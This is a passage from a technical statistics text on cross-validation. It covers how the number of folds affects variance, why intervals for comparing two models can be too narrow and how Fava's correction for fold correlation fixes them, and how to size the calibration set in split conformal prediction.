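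**The number of folds.** O'Connell and Speiser show that the number of folds doesn't affect the first-order variance of K-fold cross-validation, although many textbooks warn that more folds raise the variance because the training sets overlap more and the models become more alike. The overlap does make the losses covary, but the covariances add up to (T + 2C)/n at first order whatever K is, because each observation's share of the training is always 1/n. This result requires the learner to depend only on its training set. A ridge penalty fixed in advance for the full sample size breaks this condition, since it shrinks the coefficients more on smaller training sets.

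**Leave-one-out.** Differences between fold counts appear only in the joint terms. Random assignment to folds adds noise, which O'Connell and Speiser call split noise. Leave-one-out has none, because there is only one way to split the data into single observations. It therefore has the smallest variance in the K-fold family, provided that the variance from sampling the data does not rise as the training sets grow. For the training-average model with 100 normal outcomes, O'Connell and Speiser's formulas give two-fold cross-validation about 11 percent more variance than leave-one-out, five-fold about 2 percent, and ten-fold less than 1 percent.

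This contradicts common advice. Baygin and colleagues, for instance, list "potentially high variance" among the drawbacks of leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser regard their condition as typical of well-behaved learners, though they construct examples that violate it. The warning does hold for some learners. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) cites older results in which, for certain algorithms, leave-one-out gives exactly the same estimate as a single hold-out set. The variance from testing on one held-out observation does not shrink with n, so the joint terms must dominate for such algorithms. Textbook learners on reasonable amounts of data are far from this extreme, and for them the evidence supports O'Connell and Speiser.

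Repeating cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the results reduces only the noise from the random splits, which for K-fold is usually a small part of the total. The spread among repeated runs measures the effect of the random folds. It is not a standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from the dataset, which is the same in every run.

O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity by simulation, using a smoother that predicts by averaging nearby outcomes. They computed the variance over 100,000 simulated datasets for each of 51 combinations of scheme, sample size and measure of accuracy. The measured variance was 0.992 to 1.060 times the predicted variance. With 250 observations and squared loss, the variance fell steadily as the number of folds increased from two to five, to ten, and then to leave-one-out, as the theory predicts.

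The simple standard error accounts only for V/n, so by the identity it is adequate when T and C are negligible. In the training-average example, T and C vanish as the training set grows, because the average minimises squared loss and small movements around a minimum barely change the error. The same is true of any learner that minimises the smooth loss the analyst reports, such as least squares with squared loss or logistic regression with log loss. If the analyst fits the model to one loss and reports another, T and C can be large. In the simulation, they made up 45 percent of the first-order variance for the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome.

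### The stability condition

A standard error gives a valid interval only if the estimate is approximately normal. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved a central limit theorem for cross-validation. As n grows, the difference

(cross-validation estimate − average error of the K fitted models) ÷ √(V/n)

approaches a standard normal distribution. The target is the average error of the K models from this run, so it varies with the data. The theorem needs no training terms, because whatever the training data do to the models moves the estimate and the target together.

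The theorem requires a stable learner. To measure stability, we train one model on m observations and another on the same observations with one replaced by a fresh draw. We compute each model's loss on the same new case and subtract that model's own error. The loss stability is the mean squared difference between the two results, and Bayle and colleagues require it to shrink faster than V/n. Subtracting each model's error makes the condition easier to meet, because a replacement that raises the loss by the same amount on every case adds nothing to the loss stability.

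If the condition holds, the variance V can also be estimated from the data. Bayle and colleagues proved that two estimators of V converge to the right value. The first computes the variance of the losses within each fold, around that fold's average, and averages the results over folds. The second computes the variance of all n losses around their overall average, as the simple standard error does apart from a negligible factor. The second estimator needs one further mild stability condition, and it also works for leave-one-out. This result does not conflict with Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that no variance estimator is unbiased for every distribution and learner, because Bayle and colleagues restrict the learner, change the target and guarantee accuracy only for large samples.

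For many learners, the loss stability shrinks like 1/n², which is faster than needed. Bayle and colleagues give these examples: stochastic gradient descent, models fitted with a strong enough penalty, nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles. A learner can meet the stability condition even if it overfits badly. A one-nearest-neighbour rule, for instance, has zero training error, but replacing one observation changes only the predictions close to it.

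Least squares with d features meets the condition only if d/n is small. Replacing one of m training observations moves the prediction for a new case by an amount of order √d/m, so the squared change in the loss on that case is of order d/m², which must be small compared with 1/n. The ratio d/n is 1/20 with 50 features and 1/5 with 200. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no cut-off for d/n, but the leave-one-out calculation above puts the shortfall at 3 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

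Bayle and colleagues tested ten-fold intervals under favourable conditions. They trained random forests, neural networks and penalised regressions in deliberately stable settings, such as shallow trees and strong penalties. They drew 500 training sets at each of several sizes, from 700 to 11,000 observations, from a particle physics dataset and a flight delay dataset. The ten-fold intervals had coverage close to 95 percent for their target and were narrower than all the alternatives, including a 90/10 split. Intervals based on exact inequalities rather than a normal approximation are valid in finite samples, but the narrowest one they tried for ridge regression was 91 times as wide as the ten-fold interval. When they weakened the penalties and deepened the trees, the ten-fold intervals for a single model's error stayed accurate, but those for comparing two models did not.

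Bayle et al. and Bates et al. evaluated essentially the same interval and reached opposite conclusions. Bayle et al. used sample sizes of 700 or more, while Bates et al. mostly used 50 to 200, and the two papers also had different targets. The average error of the K fitted models is the easiest of the three targets to cover. Lei gives a stability condition under which it is interchangeable with the average error over datasets. In O'Connell and Speiser's terms, this happens when the training influence vanishes, as it does in the limit for a learner that minimises the reported loss.

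### Choosing K

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) notes that there is still no principled method for choosing the number of folds, but in the running example the considerations are few enough to fit in a table. The overstatement is the expected cross-validation estimate minus the expected error of a model trained on all 1,000 observations.

| K (model fits) | Overstatement, d = 50 | 95% half-width, d = 50 | Overstatement, d = 200 | 95% half-width, d = 200 |
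|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.419 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.000 | 0.110 |

The width of the interval hardly depends on K once K reaches 5, so the choice of K is mainly a tradeoff between bias and computing time. With 50 features, five folds are enough. With 200, five folds overstate the error by an amount close to the half-width of the interval, so ten or twenty are worth the extra computing time.

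An analyst without a formula for the error can estimate the bias by running both five and ten folds. Bates and colleagues expect the error of many models to behave like a + b/m, where m is the number of training observations. If it does, the ten-fold estimate still overstates the error by about 0.8 times the drop from the five-fold estimate to the ten-fold estimate. With 200 features, the expected drop is 0.048, so the remaining overstatement should be about 0.038, close to the true 0.036.

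*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* suggests 10 to 20 folds when outcomes are precise and 2 to 5 when they are noisy, as in surveys, so that each fold is large enough for a steady evaluation. That reasoning applies to a single held-out set, and the paper notes that the average over K folds varies much less. The pooled estimate uses all n observations for testing whatever K is, so noisy outcomes are a weak reason to use fewer folds.

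When more than ten fits are possible, O'Connell and Speiser's results favour one run with more folds over several repetitions with few folds, provided a further condition holds on how pairs of observations interact. Either way, the extra fits bring diminishing returns. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), averaging over 5 splits cut the variance of a ridge regression's estimated performance by a factor of about 1.8 compared with a single split, and 20 splits raised that factor only to about 2.2.

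Two situations call for fewer folds than the table suggests. For the AUC, ordinary K-fold compares a positive case with a negative one only if they share a fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, five folds gave a lower variance than ten at every sample size. When the data contain several records per person, K cannot exceed the number of people, and Baygin and colleagues note that the class balance among those people can limit K further.

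Fitting a model K times usually takes less than K times as long as training it once, since each fit uses only part of the data. If training time is proportional to the number of observations, ten folds take as long as nine full fits, and the final model adds one more. For some learners, even leave-one-out takes little computation. Ridge regression has an exact shortcut like the one for least squares, and in the experiments of Bayle and colleagues its leave-one-out intervals were almost identical to the ten-fold ones. For many other learners, the leave-one-out losses can be approximated from a single fit. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) uses such an approximation to build an interval for the error of the fitted model itself. On samples of 100 and 200 from a medical dataset, this method took about a fifth of the computing time of ten-fold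 cross-validation, and its intervals were 10 and 6 percent wider, respectively, than the simple ones.

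## When cross-fitted confidence intervals are too narrow

Analysts often care more about which of two models is better than about the error of either one. To compare them by cross-validation, the analyst trains both on the same folds and, for each observation, subtracts one model's out-of-fold loss from the other's. The average of the n differences estimates the difference in their errors. The analyst then builds the simple interval as for a single model, but uses the standard deviation of the differences instead of that of the losses. This interval can be much too narrow when the two models perform about equally.

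Subtracting the losses helps because the same noise affects both models. If a patient recovers unusually slowly, both models have large losses, and most of that loss cancels in the difference. In the running example with 50 features and ten folds, a single model's losses have a standard deviation of 1.50. Suppose every true weight is zero, and the analyst compares least squares with a baseline that always predicts 0, the true average outcome. The loss differences then have a standard deviation of only about 0.49, and the simple interval shrinks from ±0.093 to ±0.031.

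### Why the dependence stops vanishing

An out-of-fold loss has a large part that depends on the observation and a small part that depends on the training set. The folds are dependent only through the small part. For a single stable model, the small part shrinks as n grows while the large part does not, so the dependence becomes negligible. Subtracting one model's losses from another's removes most of the large part. If both models approach the same predictions, only training noise remains in each difference, and the dependence between folds is as large as the rest of the variation.

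Least squares with worthless features shows this exactly. Take two folds of 500, and let b₁ and b₂ be the weights estimated from each. For an observation in fold two with features x and outcome y, the loss difference is

(y − x·b₁)² − y² = (x·b₁)² − 2y(x·b₁).

The first term on the right averages to the model's excess error, the gap the analyst wants to measure. The second term is noise. Its average over fold two is −2b₁·c₂, where c₂ is the average of y times x in that fold. When the features are nearly uncorrelated, c₂ is almost the same as b₂, so the noise is about −2b₁·b₂. The same calculation for fold one gives the same value, so averaging the two folds does not reduce the noise.

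Let σ² be the variance of one loss difference and ρ the correlation between the errors of the two fold averages. Each fold average has variance 2σ²/n, so their mean has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/n.

The simple interval sets ρ to zero, but in this example ρ is about 0.85, down from 1 because of chance correlations among the features. The gap is 0.111 on average. The simple standard error is 0.022 and the correct one is 0.030, so the nominal 95% interval contains its target in only about 85% of datasets.

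Using more folds does not solve the problem. With K folds and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance is σ²[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/n. For least squares with no signal and few features, ρ is close to 1/(K − 1). With ten folds, ρ is only about 0.11, but the variance is still nearly twice what it would be if the folds were uncorrelated.

### Two stable models, one unstable comparison

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that the simple interval's conditions can fail for a comparison even when both models meet them separately. All three co-wrote the 2020 central limit theorem for cross-validation, which requires the loss stability to shrink faster than V/n. They turn this requirement into a ratio, the relative loss stability:

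n × loss stability ÷ V.

The ratio must approach zero. For a single model, V approaches a positive constant, so the ratio approaches zero if the numerator does. For a comparison of two similar models, V also goes to zero, so the ratio may not approach zero even if the loss stability shrinks quickly.

Their example is the Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets some of them exactly to zero. The data come from a linear model with independent normal features, which is about the most favourable setting possible. Each Lasso fit is stable on its own, but when a fit with penalty λ is compared to one with a slightly larger penalty, the ratio grows at least as fast as √n, so more data makes the problem worse.

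The reason is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that moves each least-squares weight towards zero by λ/n and stops at zero. Suppose the two models use penalties λ and λ + 1, with λ about √n. If a least-squares weight is well above the threshold, its two versions differ by exactly 1/n. If it is below the threshold, both versions are zero. When a feature's true weight is zero, its least-squares weight varies over a range of about 1/√n, which is also the size of the threshold, so it can land on either side. Replacing one training observation moves the weight by about 1/n and carries it across the threshold with probability of order 1/√n. When that happens, the difference between the two models changes by about 1/n. The mean squared change is therefore of order 1/(n²√n). V is of order 1/n², so the ratio is of order √n.

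The comparison is stable if every feature has a real effect, because then no weight is near the threshold, but one zero weight is enough to make it unstable. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights smoothly and never sets them to zero, gave stable comparisons in the simulations.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey simulated soft-thresholding with ten features, four of which had real effects, and ten-fold cross-validation on 100 to 100,000 observations. The errors of the estimated difference looked normal, but their variance was larger than the estimated variance, so the intervals were too narrow. A Lasso with its penalty chosen by an inner cross-validation behaved the same way. They make no claim about other learners, and they leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid. Since the errors looked normal, correcting the variance estimate might be enough to fix the intervals.

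### A central limit theorem that includes the correlation

Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, proved that this repair works under certain conditions when the target is the average loss difference of the K fitted pairs of models. Under those conditions, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with variance σ²[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/n for K folds, including leave-one-out. This holds even if the correlation ρ does not vanish.

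The theorem requires standardised loss differences without very heavy tails, a ρ that stays away from −1, and a weaker stability condition than the 2020 theorem's. That older condition forces ρ towards zero, which excludes the cases where the intervals are too narrow. In exchange for the weaker condition, Fava adds another, called locality. If all observations but one are held fixed, varying that one creates a covariance between the fold averages. The correlation ρ is the expected value of this covariance, suitably scaled. Locality means that the covariances for two different observations are nearly uncorrelated.

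The idea is similar to one used for time series, where an average of dependent measurements can still be normal if measurements far apart in time are nearly independent. Here, distance is measured between features instead of in time. Changing one patient's record in the training data of a random forest mostly alters the predictions for similar patients, so the dependence this patient creates is largely separate from the dependence created by a patient with very different features.

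Parametric learners may break the condition, because every observation affects the model through the same few weights. With a single worthless feature, the error of the two-fold least-squares comparison is about −2b₁b₂, a product of two independent normal variables, which is not normally distributed however large n becomes. The simple interval still has correct coverage in this case, and widening it for the correlation would make it too wide. With 50 features, the error is a sum of 50 such products and is much closer to normal. Caution is therefore needed mainly for parametric models with few parameters.

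Fava estimates ρ by resampling, without knowing how the learner works. With n = 1,000 and two folds, the procedure is:

1. Draw 250 observations at random from fold one (group A) and 250 from fold two (group B). Train both learners on each group.
2. Compute the loss differences of the pair trained on A for all 500 observations in fold two. Add up the differences inside group B and subtract those outside it. Divide by √250 times the standard deviation of the differences, and call the result Z₁.
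3. Do the same for the pair trained on B, using fold one and group A, to get Z₂.
4. Multiply Z₁ by Z₂.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new random groups, for instance 500 times. The average product is the estimate of ρ, cut off at −1 and 1.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the true gap between the two models, which is unknown but has the same expected value inside and outside group B. The product then picks up only the dependence that arises when A trains a pair tested on B while B trains a pair tested on A, as in cross-fitting. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the loss differences in the two folds, the corrected standard error is

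√[(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)/(2n)].

The estimate of the gap does not change. The method requires 1,000 extra fits of each learner on a quarter of the data, which take about as long as 250 fits on all the data if training time is proportional to the number of observations. It also assumes that ρ approaches a limit as n grows, since the resampled models have only half as much training data as the real ones.

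Fava tested the intervals on 2,400 simulated datasets for each combination of learner, outcome distribution and sample size. Each dataset had five normally distributed features that did not affect the mean outcome. In one design the outcomes were normal noise, and in the other the variance and skewness of the noise depended on the features. The learners were a neural network with ten hidden units and a random forest of 200 trees. One task compared the learner's squared loss with that of the training average. The other was a slope test, which regresses the outcomes on the out-of-fold predictions. The true slope was always zero, meaning that the predictions were useless.

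| Learner, noise, n | Loss comparison, ρ ignored | Loss comparison, ρ estimated | Slope test, ρ ignored | Slope test, ρ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, normal, 1,000 | 91.7% | 94.2% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Network, normal, 2,000 | 91.5% | 94.8% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Network, skewed, 1,000 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Network, skewed, 2,000 | 92.1% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Forest, normal, 1,000 | 85.5% | 94.5% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
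| Forest, normal, 2,000 | 87.5% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Forest, skewed, 1,000 | 89.0% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| Forest, skewed, 2,000 | 90.4% | 95.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The nominal 95 percent intervals had coverage between 84.5 and 92.75 percent when ρ was ignored, and between 94.1 and 95.8 percent when it was estimated. With 2,400 datasets, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 0.4 points, so the corrected intervals are within about two standard errors of 95 percent. Under a normal approximation, coverage of 85.5 percent corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8, and 91.7 percent to about 0.3. With the worst slope test, 15.5 percent of datasets that contained no relationship would appear to have one, about three times the intended 5 percent.

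These results are strong evidence for two flexible learners with few features, two folds and at least 1,000 observations, but they don't cover smaller samples or hundreds of features. Fava also lists estimating the value of a learned treatment rule as a use for the method. If many patients respond equally well to both treatments, the rule's choice for them depends on training noise, so the rules from different folds may still disagree as the sample grows.

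### What the alternatives give up

*Model Class Selection* (Cecil and Mentch, 2025) proved that the ordinary normal test on a single held-out set is valid in large samples even when the loss differences shrink, provided that extreme values do not dominate the standardised differences. The held-out differences are independent, like the held-out losses of a single model. However, the test uses only part of the data, and another random split could give a different result.

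When the models are nearly equal, however, a half split loses little precision compared with two-fold cross-fitting. Its variance is 2σ²/n, against σ²(1 + ρ)/n for cross-fitting, so with ρ = 0.85 the correct cross-fitted interval is only 4 percent narrower. Cross-fitting gains more when most of the data must go to training. A 90/10 split has variance 10σ²/n, and even if the variance of ten-fold cross-fitting doubles to 2σ²/n, its interval is less than half as wide.

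In sequential training, the analyst trains on fold one and tests on fold two, then trains on folds one and two and tests on fold three. Each model is tested only on data that come after its training data, so the test errors are uncorrelated. But fold one is never used for testing, and the early models have little training data.

An analyst can combine p-values from many random splits by computing one from each held-out set and reporting twice their median. This is valid however the p-values depend on each other. If the null hypothesis is true, on average at most 2.5 percent of them are below 0.025, so the chance that at least half are below 0.025 is at most 5 percent. By the same argument, a majority vote combines confidence intervals by keeping the values that lie in more than half of them. To guarantee 95 percent coverage, each interval must have 97.5 percent coverage and all must have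 the same target, which may not hold when the fitted models differ. Because both methods are valid under the worst possible dependence, they usually have less power than the data allow.

**Wider standard errors.** Some methods inflate the standard error or add random noise to the comparison to keep its variance above zero. The intervals are valid but wider than necessary. Bayle, Janson and Mackey offer another conservative method, which computes a 97.5% interval for each model's error and then takes the smallest and largest differences between the two intervals as the endpoints. This requires only individual stability, but the noise shared by the two models no longer cancels. In the example with worthless features and ten folds, the resulting interval has a half-width of about 0.21, compared with roughly 0.04 for a correct paired interval. In their soft-thresholding simulations, it was wider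 by orders of magnitude.

**Repeated cross-fitting with a pre-test.** Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, starts from a central limit theorem for the error of a single learner. It places no restriction on how fast the models converge, only that they approach some limit. If the analyst tests on a share π of the data and repeats the random split M times, the variance is larger than that of cross-fitting by a factor of

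(1/π + M − 1)/M.

This agrees with the factor of 1.9 that O'Connell and Speiser's identity gives for ten random 90/10 splits. The theorem does not help when two models approach the same limit, because the variance of the difference then goes to zero. For that case, Fava (2025) tests whether the model from any split beats a simple baseline fitted on the whole sample. If the test rejects, the analyst uses the normal interval, and otherwise stretches it to include zero.

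The pre-test accounts for the dependence between splits but compares losses on different sets of observations, so less of the shared noise cancels. The resulting interval can also overstate the advantage of a model that is only slightly better than the baseline. A stricter pre-test that requires a minimum improvement removes this risk but has less power.

Repetition also makes two researchers with the same data less likely to disagree because of their random folds. Fava (2025) derives a margin that the difference between their p-values will exceed only with a chosen small probability. A p-value of 0.03 with a margin of 0.04 would call for more repetitions, because a second researcher could get a p-value above 0.05. The suggested rule of thumb is to use at least n/10 repetitions.

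Fava (2025) compared several of these methods on 319 households in Accra, Ghana, 22 of which were below the poverty line 13 years after the survey recorded their features. Fava fitted random forests with three folds and 200 repetitions.

| Method | Top third minus bottom third by predicted risk, share in poverty | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-fitting | 7.6 points | 0.2 to 15.0 | 0.023 |
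| Twice the median | 8.3 points | −5.2 to 20.8 | 0.228 |
| Sequential training | not reported | not reported | 0.150 |

Only repeated cross-fitting found a significant difference. This does not show that it is the better method, since nobody knows the true difference. Its interval uses the normal approximation, which Fava says can fail when the model approaches a constant prediction, and this is hard to rule out with 22 poor households. The separate pre-test gives firmer support, since it consistently found that the forests had a lower error than the sample average, while the other methods did not.

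### Limits for any method without assumptions

The methods above apply to the models that the analyst fitted, or to a null hypothesis that covers all of them. The claim that random forests beat neural networks on this kind of data is instead about the learners' average performance over possible training sets. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved that a test has limited power to settle such claims if it relies only on running the learner. A very simple test comes close to the best achievable power, so more elaborate resampling can add little. Assuming that the learner is stable does not remove the limit, and a similar limit applies to comparisons of two learners.

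A dataset of 1,000 observations contains only one independent training set of 1,000. Refitting on overlapping subsets shows how the learner behaves on this dataset but gives little information about how it would behave on others. To make claims about other datasets, an analyst must collect several datasets, study much smaller training sets or make assumptions about the learner.

### Checking an interval on data with no signal

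An analyst can measure how far the simple interval falls short for a particular pair of learners by running the whole comparison on artificial data in which the features carry no information:

1. Generate n rows of features that keep each feature's distribution and the rank correlations among them. Fava (2025) built simulated households this way. Draw each row's outcome at random from the observed outcomes, ignoring the features.
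2. Run the planned comparison unchanged, with the same folds, tuning and learners. Record the estimated gap and its simple standard error.
3. Compute the true gap for the models just fitted. For squared loss, the outcome noise cancels, so the gap is the average of (f(x) − μ)² − (g(x) − μ)² over a large number of newly generated rows. Here f and g are the two models and μ is the average observed outcome. Fava (2026) used 65,000 rows per fitted model.
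4. Repeat several hundred times and count how often the interval contains the true gap. With 500 repetitions, a correct 95% interval should do so in roughly 93 to 97 percent of them.

The true gap in step 3 is usually not zero, because a flexible model fitted to noise predicts worse than a constant. An analyst who checks only whether the interval contains zero would mistake this real gap for a fault in the interval.

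The interval is too narrow by a factor equal to the standard deviation of the errors (estimated gap minus true gap) divided by the average simple standard error. This factor is about 1.36 for least squares with 50 worthless features and two folds. About 100 repetitions are enough to estimate it to within roughly 7 percent, which helps when each repetition requires twenty model fits.

Multiplying the simple standard error by the factor is a rough correction. The corrected standard error tends to be too large when one model is clearly better, because the dependence then matters less. When the two models are the same learner with different penalties, the analyst should also simulate outcomes from a fitted model in which only some features matter, because the Lasso comparison became unstable in that case.

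## Reserving a calibration set for prediction intervals

Unlike the confidence intervals so far, a prediction interval must be wide enough to allow for errors on individual cases. If those errors were known to be normal with standard deviation s, the prediction ± 1.645 × s would give 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction reaches the same coverage without assuming a particular error distribution, because it measures the errors on reserved data. *Conformal Prediction* (Zeni, Fontana and Vantini, 2020) describes how Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as a fast substitute for an older method that retrains the model for every new case.

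### The procedure

Let α be the share of new cases that the interval may miss, so that α = 0.1 for 90% coverage.

1. Randomly divide the n observations into a training set of n₁ and a calibration set of n₂.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. Compute the absolute residual of each calibration case, which is the distance between its outcome and the model's prediction.
4. Sort the n₂ absolute residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n₂ + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
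5. For a new case, report the model's prediction ± q.

In the running example with a half split, k is ⌈501 × 0.9⌉ = 451. With 50 features, the 451st smallest of the 500 absolute residuals is about 1.74 on average, so the interval is about 3.48 long, compared with 3.29 for a perfect model.

Using the training residuals in step 3 would make the interval too short. If the analyst trained on all 1,000 observations and took q from their residuals, the nominal 90% interval would contain only about 88% of new outcomes with 50 features and 81% with 200. A calibration set is vulnerable to the same forms of leakage as a held-out half.

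### Why the coverage is right on average

After training, the model is a fixed function. The calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one population, so their n₂ + 1 absolute residuals are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n₂ + 1. It is no larger than q exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

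P(the interval contains the new outcome) = k/(n₂ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n₂ + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it further. With 500 calibration cases and no ties, the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02 percent.

The argument holds for any model and any distribution of outcomes. A bad model has large residuals, so it gets a wide interval with the same coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the proof requires only exchangeability, so the cases need not be independent.

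The calibration set must be large enough for the k-th smallest residual to exist. If k exceeds n₂, the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely long. The smallest usable set has 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

The proof applies to the model from step 2. An analyst who then retrains on all 1,000 observations and keeps the old q loses the guarantee, because the calibration cases have now influenced the model. For least squares, coverage rises because the retrained model has smaller errors on new cases. In the running example, its intervals would contain about 91 percent of new outcomes with 50 features and 94 percent with 200. These intervals are longer than necessary, and with a less stable learner they might instead contain too few outcomes.

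### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The probability above is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, but the analyst has only one, and its residuals may be small by chance. The relevant measure is then training-conditional coverage, the share of new cases that will fall inside intervals built from this dataset.

Its distribution follows from the same ranks. Let F(s) be the probability that a new absolute residual is at most s. The training-conditional coverage is F(q). If the residuals have a continuous distribution, applying F to them turns them into n₂ independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of these. The k-th smallest of n₂ uniform numbers has the distribution called

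Beta(k, n₂ + 1 − k),

with mean k/(n₂ + 1), the average coverage found above. No property of the model or the data appears in it except the number of calibration cases. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to Vovk in 2012. Unlike average coverage, it requires independent observations, and exchangeability is not enough.

For 90% intervals the Beta distribution gives these values.

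| Calibration cases | k | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

A larger calibration set barely changes average coverage, but makes it less likely that the set drawn will give low coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise distinguishes the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, which the usual guarantee fixes, from its lower tail, which gives the frequency of calibration sets with low coverage.

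An analyst who can't accept an even chance that coverage falls somewhat short of 1 − α can take a larger residual in step 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as running the procedure at a stricter nominal level, chosen so that coverage falls below 1 − α with only a small probability δ. For 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, an analyst with 500 calibration cases takes the 462nd smallest residual instead of the 451st, which makes the interval about 7 percent longer. With 100 cases, the analyst takes the 96th instead of the 91st, and the interval is about 20 percent longer.

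The Beta distribution also helps in judging a coverage check. Suppose the analyst calibrates on 500 cases, and the intervals then contain 172 of 200 fresh outcomes, or 86 percent. The coverage itself has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that a finite test set adds more randomness. The combined standard deviation is about 2.5 points, so 86 percent is low but does not prove a fault.

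### When the average hides a problem

Step 5 gives every case an interval of the same width, which *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) names as a major limitation. Suppose the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of a hospital's patients and 3 for the other half, and the model predicts both means perfectly. Intervals with a half-width of about 3.85 contain 90 percent of all outcomes, but they contain nearly every outcome in the first group and only 80 percent in the second.

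One remedy is to replace the absolute residual with another score. Conformalized quantile regression trains two models on the training set, one for the 5th percentile of the outcome given the features and one for the 95th. A calibration case's score is the distance from its outcome to the nearer end of that range, negative if the outcome lies inside. The analyst extends the range at both ends by the k-th smallest score. The coverage proof still holds because it uses only the ranks of the scores, and the interval is now wider for patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

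Another remedy is to calibrate each group separately. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) predicted how the volumes of two brain regions change over time in 2,200 people, some with Alzheimer's disease. With one calibration for everybody, the 90% bands had less than 90% coverage in several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment and Asian participants. Separate calibration brought coverage in these groups to about 90%, but it requires a calibration set for each group. Asian participants made up 4% of the sample, or about 16 of the 414 people reserved for calibration. That is enough for a finite 90% interval, but a finite 95% interval requires at least 19.

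Absolute residuals also make intervals longer than necessary when the noise is skewed or the model's predictions are consistently too high or too low. The analyst can instead keep the signs and add a low and a high residual to the prediction to get the two ends of the interval, for instance with a 5% miss rate on each side. Das and colleagues show that a constant bias in the model does not lengthen this interval, because it shifts both ends equally. For 90% coverage, this method needs at least 19 calibration cases, compared with 9 for absolute residuals.

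None of these remedies helps if new cases come from a different population. In the running example with 50 features and a half split, the interval would contain only about 77 percent of a second hospital's outcomes if their noise variance were 2 instead of 1. The calibration residuals would not reveal the problem, but 100 labelled cases from the second hospital normally would.

### What the calibration set costs

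A model trained on fewer observations has larger residuals, which lengthen the prediction interval. For normal noise, the interval's length is proportional to the square root of the model's mean squared error. Training on 500 observations instead of 900 lengthens the 90% interval by about 2 percent with 50 features (√1.111 against √1.059) and by about 14 percent with 200 (√1.669 against √1.286).

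A small calibration set also makes prediction intervals longer on average. The k-th smallest residual varies from one calibration set to the next, and it overshoots by more than it undershoots because large residuals are spread further apart than moderate ones. The next table includes both effects.

| Calibration share | Expected length, d = 50 | Expected length, d = 200 | Standard deviation of coverage |
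|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 3.42 | 3.82 | 2.1 points |
| 30% | 3.43 | 3.91 | 1.7 points |
| 40% | 3.45 | 4.04 | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 3.48 | 4.26 | 1.3 points |

With 50 features, the interval length barely depends on the split, so calibrating on half the data gives steadier coverage with almost no increase in length. With 200 features, calibrating on half the data makes the interval 13 percent longer than calibrating on 10 percent, but the coverage varies less than half as much.

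More calibration data cannot make up for too little training data. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) tested this in simulations that held the training block fixed and lengthened the calibration block. The error in interval length due to calibration halved at each step, falling from 0.078 to 0.010 in one setting. The total excess length leveled off at a value determined by the squared error of the model's predictions, and only more training data lowered it.

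### The length-optimal split

As late as 2023, *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) could say that the optimal ratio was not known. Das and colleagues derived one from an expansion of the interval's expected length. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the expected length is approximately

2Q(p) + 2G × (expected excess error) + Q″(p) × p(1 − p)/(n₂ + 2), with p = k/(n₂ + 1).

Q(p) is the value that the absolute noise stays below with probability p, and Q″ is its second derivative. G is −f′/(2f) evaluated at Q(p), where f is the density of the noise. The first term is the length for a perfect model, slightly inflated because k is rounded up. The second is the extra length from imperfect training, which shrinks as n₁ grows. The third is the extra length from a finite calibration set, which shrinks as n₂ grows.

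For normal noise with variance 1 and 90% coverage, the expansion becomes roughly

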